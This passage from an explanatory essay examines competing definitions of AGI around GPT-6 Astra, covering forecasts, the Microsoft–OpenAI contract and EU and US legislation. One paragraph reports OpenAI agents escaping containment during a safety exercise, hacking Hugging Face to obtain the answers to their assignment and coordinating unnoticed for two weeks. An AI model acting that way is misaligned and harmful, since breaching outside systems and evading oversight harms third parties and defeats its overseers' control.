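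The ENIAC comparison has a similar limit. Later computers were faster and had more memory, but they were general in the same sense as ENIAC. People disagree about whether future AI will likewise differ from the models of 2023 only in degree.

### What the critics said was missing

Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though it did them faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark presumably referred to the tasks he had given it. If he meant that Astra could do everything he can, it would be an odd objection to AGI, because such a machine would meet almost any human-level standard and fall short only of superintelligence.

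The second part is harder to judge. OpenAI says that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. It also says that Astra improved a term in a result about large gaps between primes, which had not changed for more than 80 years. These results are new in history, but they improve known bounds on known problems, so someone who expects a creative spark to produce new questions could accept them and still agree with Goertzel. Bauschard reports that Mike Knoop of ARC Prize also considers invention the major remaining gap.

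Bach objects to the vast computing power that current systems use for even the simplest query and to the amount they have to read. Under Chollet's definition, only the second objection would matter. Wang's definition gives Bach more support because it includes limited resources. Under a breadth definition, neither objection matters, because a system can have every human ability and still be wasteful.

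Marcus thought Astra was a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, an approach he had advocated for years, but he wanted to know how reliably it could do this elsewhere. He expected it to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world ones. The gap between its FrontierMath and AutomationBench scores is roughly what he would predict, although an office workflow can also have a checkable outcome. When Huang made his claim, Marcus replied that it came with "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester points out that Marcus had helped write a definition, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, but then argued from the ten tasks in his bet.

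Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This prediction is easy to test. A single such failure would refute the claim that Astra has matched all human mental abilities, which is the standard Walsh had in mind, but it would prove very little under "Levels of AGI", which requires a given level of performance only on most tasks.

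Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same magazine that she did not believe Astra was AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But if there is nothing to judge it by, it seems that nobody can say Astra is not AGI either. Her questions about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" are more useful. She asked which humans, at what, and with which tools.

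The economist Basil Halperin, of the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". That weekend he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Although this was one task and an older model, it illustrates why OpenAI's Charter specifies "highly autonomous" systems, since a system that needs constant supervision saves very little time.

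### Astra under each definition

The verdicts in the table below apply to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. Both newer models beat GPT-6 Astra on some benchmarks, but neither would change a verdict. "Not tested" means that nobody seems to have published a result that would settle the matter.

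| Definition or test | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does many things nobody directly trained it to do (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Language models could already do this in 2023 |
| Matches the median skilled adult at most tasks ("Competent" in "Levels of AGI") | Not tested | There is no agreed list of tasks and no comparison with skilled adults |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not tested, probably not met | No published AGI Score; GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and Astra keeps nothing between conversations by default |
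| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Impossible to test exactly | No program can compute the score, and the definition sets no threshold for AGI |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Not met | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which ARC Prize expects a future AGI to master; 99.9% with OpenAI's memory settings |
| Keeps adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources (Wang) | Not met | The model's parameters stop changing when OpenAI releases it |
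| Generalises to fundamentally new areas (Wang and Goertzel) | Not tested | It can direct a robot's gripper, but outsiders do not know how much robotics was in its training data |
| Has ideas that are new to it | Probably met in mathematics | The new results on gaps between primes |
| Can create explanations in any subject (Deutsch) | Not tested | Deutsch offers no fixed test; new bounds on prime gaps are not a new theory of anything |
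| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not met | At least as good as a professional on 20.8% of Remote Labor Index projects, which include no physical work |
| Is "generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | Impossible to test as worded | The phrase specifies no tasks, no comparison group and no threshold |
| Can create a company worth $1 billion (Huang in March) | Not tested | An analyst told Roytburg that this remains "a hypothetical" until such a company exists |
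| Can do eight of the ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not met so far | Marcus knew of no successes on September 3; a later summary reports one or two |

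## How the definition changes forecasts

Within about ten days around the release of GPT-6 Astra, three OpenAI leaders gave different answers about how close the company was to AGI. Altman told *Time* that it was not quite there, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had come 80% of the way, and Brockman thought AGI might already have arrived. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") collected these remarks. All three presumably had access to the same models, so they probably disagreed more about the definition of AGI than about the technology.

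A forecast of AGI depends on how fast AI will improve and on what will count as AGI. Two people who expect the same progress can therefore give dates years apart.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and "general AI". A single system has to meet all four of a question's criteria to settle it.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
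|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal | pass a two-hour Turing test in which sceptical judges can also send images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
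| Mathematics or programming | match the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics exam, working from images of the pages | solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS at the first attempt |
| Games or physical work | explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

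In September 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 16, 2027. For general AI, Longterm Wiki gives a median of mid-2030. Its summary treats GPT-4o and o3 as current models, so it probably also dates from 2025. Both medians are too old to show what forecasters think now, but the gap of about three years is still informative because Metaculus forecasters were looking at much the same technology in both cases.

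The model car probably accounts for much of that gap. By 2025, leading models could average about 90% on MMLU, but robots were far behind. Language models still did badly at household chores in the humanoid test of November 2026. Someone who thinks general intelligence is purely mental would ignore the car and give an earlier date.

The weaker question has a different problem: someone has to run the tests. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, and AI companies have little reason to spend time on a video game from 1984. Under the Metaculus (2023) rules, a confident and credible statement from the developers is enough, and if people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is when someone first described the system in public, so it may turn out to be in the past.

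A Manifold market with matching wording for general AI can also resolve based on a statement from the developers that a system meets the criteria. A statement like "Welcome to the AGI era" would not be enough.

Neither list includes a test of creativity. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model that cannot create new capabilities for itself could meet the criteria for general AI. Traders in this small market give a 76% chance that the market's creator will judge the criteria too weak.

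### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist once unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", which would be possible once machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

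Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopted them. Both excluded tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

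The wording must therefore explain much of the difference. "Task" may bring to mind something short and well defined, while "occupation" suggests a surgeon or a plumber handling unpredictable problems. People with nearly equivalent definitions can still disagree about dates if the wording makes them imagine different things.

The survey's dates are now mainly of historical interest. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated that progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

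### Half, 90% or 99%

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work, while Hinton's definition requires it to match them at "nearly all" mental tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI does a freelance project at least as well as a professional, can illustrate how much such words matter.

The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, 13 months later. Suppose success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. If *p* is the success rate and *t* is the number of months after November 2026, the logistic curve through these two points is:

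ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −0.35 + 0.255*t*

On this curve, the odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), double about every 2.7 months. A success rate of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, 90% to odds of 9, and 99% to odds of 99, so going from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%.

| Threshold | Months after November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 | December 2026 |
| 90% | about 10 | September 2027 |
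| 99% | about 19 | June 2028 |

This example illustrates the effect of a threshold and is not a forecast. A logistic curve can pass through any two rising points between 0% and 100%, whether or not progress follows one. Testing conditions also changed between the two scores. If the second score had been Claude Opus 5.5's 21.3%, the curve would have reached 50% after about 7 months, 90% after 19, and 99% after 33.

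The curve also assumes that AI will eventually succeed at every project. If 3% of the projects had briefs so confusing that judges would never accept an AI's work, a forecast for a 90% threshold might still give a date, but the correct forecast for a 99% threshold would be "never".

### Half the time or four times in five

Reliability has a similar effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which fits a logistic curve to an AI's results on tasks of different lengths. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. (It is not how long the AI can work, since AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.)

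For GPT-6 Astra, Huxiu reports a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. These figures are second-hand, but earlier models showed the same pattern. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 50% and 80% of the time, grow at similar rates. If both trends continue, the 80% horizon will take about a year to grow from 70 minutes to 12 hours. Someone who requires 80% reliability on 12-hour tasks would therefore date that ability about a year later than someone who accepts 50%.

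Many employers would want more than 80% reliability, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through Astra's two reported figures gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but this probably reflects extrapolating too far rather than Astra's actual ability.

Two models with the same 50% success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks belong to the first group could use such a model quite safely. A model that failed unpredictably at half of all tasks would be much less useful, although it could have the same time horizon.

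The choice of tasks also matters. METR's tests consist mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In May 2026, METR warned that its test could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 12 hours, though the new tasks may explain part of the difference.

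*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that would move a forecast date by four or five months.

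Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What Chollet's date refers to

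In 2025, Chollet shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. He meant a system that could learn any skill a person can, about as efficiently as a person. His estimate therefore cannot be compared directly with a forecast that defines AGI by paid work.

For example, if each of the switchboard's thousand specialists needed a huge amount of training, together they could meet OpenAI's Charter definition but not Chollet's. Conversely, a system that learns as efficiently as a person could meet Chollet's definition but not the Charter's, because it might be of little use to an employer at first, just as a bright school-leaver cannot immediately do a surgeon's job.

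Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not settle his forecast, because the games test only one kind of learning.

### Close to the border

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has compared AGI to a region whose exact borders matter only as you approach it. In the Remote Labor Index example, the 50% and 99% thresholds were about 18 months apart. That gap hardly matters to someone who expects AGI around 2060, but if the first threshold is a month away, the choice of threshold determines nearly the whole forecast.

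The 2023 survey fits Irving's comparison less well, because researchers who thought the region was decades away still gave dates 69 years apart. People may have very different ideas of how wide the region is when it is still far away. But Irving's practical advice is sound, since a company or government that has to act before AI reaches a certain ability needs to know which ability.

### Forecasting a particular milestone

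For this reason, some forecasters now predict specific milestones instead of AGI. A new name alone does not help much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but people could still disagree about how intelligent the AI has to be.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to describe choices that a company might face. The table gives its definitions of three milestones, and the last two columns are inferences from them.

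| Milestone | Definition | Breadth needed | Creativity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | software work only | mostly ideas that are new to the system |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | AI research only | probably a great deal, including the choice of what to study |
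| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | nearly every mental ability | as much as the best experts have |

Only TED-AI resembles the broad definitions of AGI. Todd notes that AI could transform society without being very general, for example if it were superb at science but couldn't do most other jobs. He thinks AI research may be automated before most other work.

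Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects that people would use an SAR to build better AI, and would soon reach a TED-AI or something more capable. If so, the narrower SAR milestone matters more to anyone preparing for the broader TED-AI milestone, because there may be little time between them.

Mowshowitz also points out that forecasters may be predicting different stages of the same process. Their dates could refer to when a system with a certain ability exists, when it affects the physical world, or when people can no longer change the outcome. A forecast of AGI in 2028 could therefore be consistent with a forecast of mass unemployment in 2035.

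### Disagreements that remain

Once forecasters agree on a milestone, their remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the world than about definitions. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz used the same definition of an SAR but thought one was somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

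Different methods also gave different dates for the same milestone. The forecasters' main model, adjusted to fit recent evidence, gave a median of February 2027 for an SAR, while a simple extrapolation of how much AI speeds up researchers' work gave mid-2028. This gap is about as large as that between the 50% and 99% thresholds in the Remote Labor Index example, so defining a milestone precisely does not guarantee a precise date.

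A precise milestone may also need a measurable proxy, such as METR's time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he had reduced the 80% time horizon he thought it would need from three years to one, without changing his definition of the milestone. If horizons double every four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

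By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered this a serious weakness. They did not know which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up software engineers at AI companies.

The most influential evidence for the November forecasts came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

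The same estimate shows that a numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's own milestone for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress to be twice as fast as before and the increase to be plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already reached it, whereas Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, so whether Anthropic has reached the milestone may depend on whether AI has to be responsible for the whole doubling.

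### Does automated AI research need creativity?

An SAR would need to be good at AI research as a whole, but it would not need to understand medicine or run a restaurant. Some AI research is easy to check. If an AI changes a training program and the resulting model learns faster, the improvement can be measured. A system could make many such discoveries by trying a huge number of variations, much as AlphaEvolve did in mathematics.

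Choosing a research direction is harder to automate this way, because the results may take months and the AI first has to decide what to measure. METR's November update included tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

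In a typical run of the adjusted model, which gives the earliest forecast of February 2027, AI already has the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. Producing no useful evaluation designs is a poor result for systems that are supposed to have reached that level, although designing evaluations is only one part of AI research, and a median researcher might also fail to impress METR's staff.

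Creativity may also matter less than the definition of an SAR suggests. A company could prefer a million tireless AI researchers with mediocre judgement to a small team of brilliant people without AI, if experiments were cheap enough to test most of the mediocre ideas. But large training runs are expensive, so even a million researchers would have to choose a few ideas to test at full scale.

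## How laws, contracts and safety policies use the distinction

Definitions in contracts and laws are harder to change than a forecaster's definition of AGI, and they can determine who receives billions of dollars or who goes to prison. For several years, one of the most valuable contracts in the technology industry depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

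Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to use its technology. According to OpenAI's website, the licence covered only "pre-AGI technology", and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft one to object. The definition in OpenAI's Charter would not have settled a dispute, because it depends on how much "economically valuable work" an AI can do, and that amount varies with whether one counts tasks, jobs, hours or wages.

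In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would meet it once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor guide to breadth. A narrow program might pass the test by designing several best-selling drugs. A very general system might fail it because of competition. If three companies each sold an AI that could do any desk job, they might cut prices until none of them made much profit, even while the systems replaced millions of workers. The reported test also concerned the ability to generate profits, not profits already earned, so the companies that agreed to it could have disagreed about a sales forecast.

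OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on October 28, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent panel of experts must now verify the claim. The announcement did not name the experts or give the standard they would use. Less now depends on their verdict, because Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI comes sooner.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
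|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | through 2032, including models developed after AGI | through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | until AGI | ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | not mentioned in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, set well above what the leading models of the time had needed. Computing power is much easier to check than generality, so lawmakers have also used it as a substitute.

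In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed, according to Willison (2026). Two months later they dropped the AGI trigger. Under the terms they announced on April 27, the revenue payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took this phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

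Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" a little over four months later. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel. If the panel had confirmed it, both the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods would have ended. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler reports that he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

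The two companies had expensive lawyers and a lot of money at stake, yet they replaced AGI with dates and a cap. This suggests that the concept was hard to use in a contract. The evidence is not conclusive, because both companies also had commercial reasons for a new deal. OpenAI, for example, gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider.

### "Significant generality" in European law

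The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general AI without mentioning AGI. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This bar is far lower than the bar for AGI because the definition doesn't compare models with people. In Todd's terms, a model that is general but weak could qualify.

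The Act does not define "significant generality". Its introductory text suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, have it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission proposed a more practical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission made an exception for models with a narrow set of abilities, so a model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computing power its training took.

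A common rule of thumb for language models gives an idea of the scale:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup>, calculations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text takes about 10<sup>25</sup>.

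Above the Act's second, higher threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold.

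Computing power is useful as a legal test because developers can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. But it measures how much work went into a model, not how many things the model can do. A developer could use 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train a program that only plays chess, which is why the Commission needed the additional condition about language. Better training methods also let later models reach the same ability with less computation. And a training threshold doesn't count the computation a model uses while answering, even though increasing it raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1. The thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine, but a poor way to judge how general or dangerous they are.

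The Act handles narrow AI differently, through "high-risk" rules that depend mainly on what people use a system for, so a simple program that sorts job applications can fall under them. This works poorly for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list everything customers will do with it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which are separate from the duties for general-purpose models, to December 2027 and August 2028.

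The European rules have a gap for the most advanced models. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the Commission's power to evaluate a model also begins only once the model is on the market. OpenAI's internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was more capable than the one it was selling, and a model like that may stay outside the rules while the company keeps it in-house.

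### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that "advanced" means at least 10<sup>25</sup> training calculations, the same as the EU's second threshold. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

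The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during the month. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that matches people counts as AGI under most definitions based on breadth, so the early version would have banned AGI while calling it superintelligence. The table compares this early definition with those in the bill as introduced and in a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938.

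| Proposal | Definition of superintelligence | "Advanced" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, **or** could disempower humanity | no figure given |
| Sanders and Casar, bill as introduced | exceeds people in most domains or tasks, **or** could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | 10<sup>25</sup> calculations or more |
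| S. 2938 | works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, **and** could modify itself to escape human control | more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations |

The introduced version is narrower than the summary, but it still doesn't specify which people to compare a system with. A model might outperform the average adult in most domains but the best specialists in very few. The phrase "domains or tasks" also raises the problem of how to count tasks again.

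A system must have all three properties to meet the definition in S. 2938, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill would use that definition to set what a government testing programme looks for, where imprecision does less harm than in a criminal law. The Secretary of Energy could also change the bill's definition of advanced AI through a rule approved by Congress, according to Congress Docket. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

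Most of the criticism concerns another part of the bill, which would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together describe five of the six listed traits:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
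- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to deceive humans
- the ability to modify its own functions

A system would need only one of these traits to fall under the ban, which would cover developing, possessing, funding or deploying it, including inside a company. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

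Reason's Del Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists, since its sponsors had announced that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". This criticism is convincing. The word "automate" is unqualified, whereas people could argue about whether a company whose progress has doubled has "greatly" accelerated its research. Casar has replied to a broader worry by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, but this doesn't answer Schlangen's point about the leading models.

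Some of the traits also apply well beyond general AI. A poker program that bluffs might count as deceiving humans, depending on how a court read the words. The ability to modify one's own functions could include continual learning, which Wang's definition of intelligence requires. That wording could apply to a hearing aid that keeps adjusting to its owner as well as to a system that rewrites itself, which Congress may have good reasons to restrict.

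Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that it might attract Republican support. The skinny bill would need to define the term, because the existing bill uses it only once and does not define it.

The US government's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". A week later, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their name for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Sanders and Casar, meanwhile, want to make "artificial superintelligence" a crime. Lawmakers can avoid mistakes by defining the word in each statute, but voters and journalists will not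 always look up the definition.

### Should the law restrict generality?

Critics of a ban also point to the benefits it might prevent. Daniel Castro (2026), president of the think tank ITIF, argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, thinks society could get most of these benefits without AGI.

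In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre interprets the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers each property manageable alone but the combination dangerous, because a system with all three can replace people and may escape their control. He proposes stricter rules and greater legal liability for systems with more of these properties, and caps of about 10<sup>27</sup> calculations for training a system and 10<sup>20</sup> calculations per second for running it. Developers would concentrate instead on "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties.

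His scheme would classify some familiar systems roughly like this:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | low | low | high |
| Self-driving car | high | low | high |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | low | high | high |
| The same chatbot running as an agent | high | high | high |

One good argument for treating generality as a risk is that general systems are harder to test. The makers of a transcription program can check most of the ways people will use it. Nobody can do this for a system that accepts any request, so some of its dangerous abilities may remain unknown until after its release.

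A general system can also combine abilities in ways its makers did not plan. During a safety exercise in 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents sent one another tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The agents had to get online, coordinate and break into another company's computers, none of which a chess engine could do, however well it played.

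Aguirre's line is hard to maintain in practice, however. The last two rows of the table contain the same model and differ only in the harness. If a company releases a chatbot as a tool, a customer may be able to turn it into an agent in an afternoon. The early summary of the Sanders-Casar bill addressed this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify, but that would bring most chatbots back under the ban. Generality is also a matter of degree, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six steps illustrate, so a regulator would have to choose a step.

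It is also uncertain how many benefits narrow tools could provide. AlphaFold is the best example for Aguirre's position. But general-purpose models wrote the major mathematical proofs of 2026, and the unit distance proof applied number theory to geometry, so a system restricted to geometry would probably have missed it.

### Narrow and dangerous, general and restricted

A law that targeted only general AI would not cover some dangerous narrow systems. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment with a narrow program that designed drug molecules. The program normally avoided toxic molecules, but the researchers changed it to prefer them. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The team made none of them, and an attacker would still have to synthesise the chemical.

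Biological design models raise a similar problem. In 2025 King and colleagues used models from the Evo family, which learn from DNA much as language models learn from text, to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data, a sensible safeguard that does not depend on how general the model is.

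An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Policies can also restrict particular abilities of general systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general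 goal. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating, Critical, for cyberattacks. Constantin reports that both versions of the model, including the one for vetted business users, block its most advanced cyber abilities. Astra fails several definitions of AGI and remains untested on others, so a safety rule that applied only to AGI would not clearly have covered it.

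Thresholds for abilities are also easier to test than AGI, because evaluators know what they are looking for. They can give a model a copy of a well-defended computer network and see whether it gets in. A failure on one attempt is weaker evidence than a success, since a better harness or more time might have changed the result.

This approach has a serious weakness, because a list of dangerous abilities can include only those somebody has thought of, and a general system is the most likely to have others. Breadth is therefore still a good reason to test a model more widely, though not to ban it.

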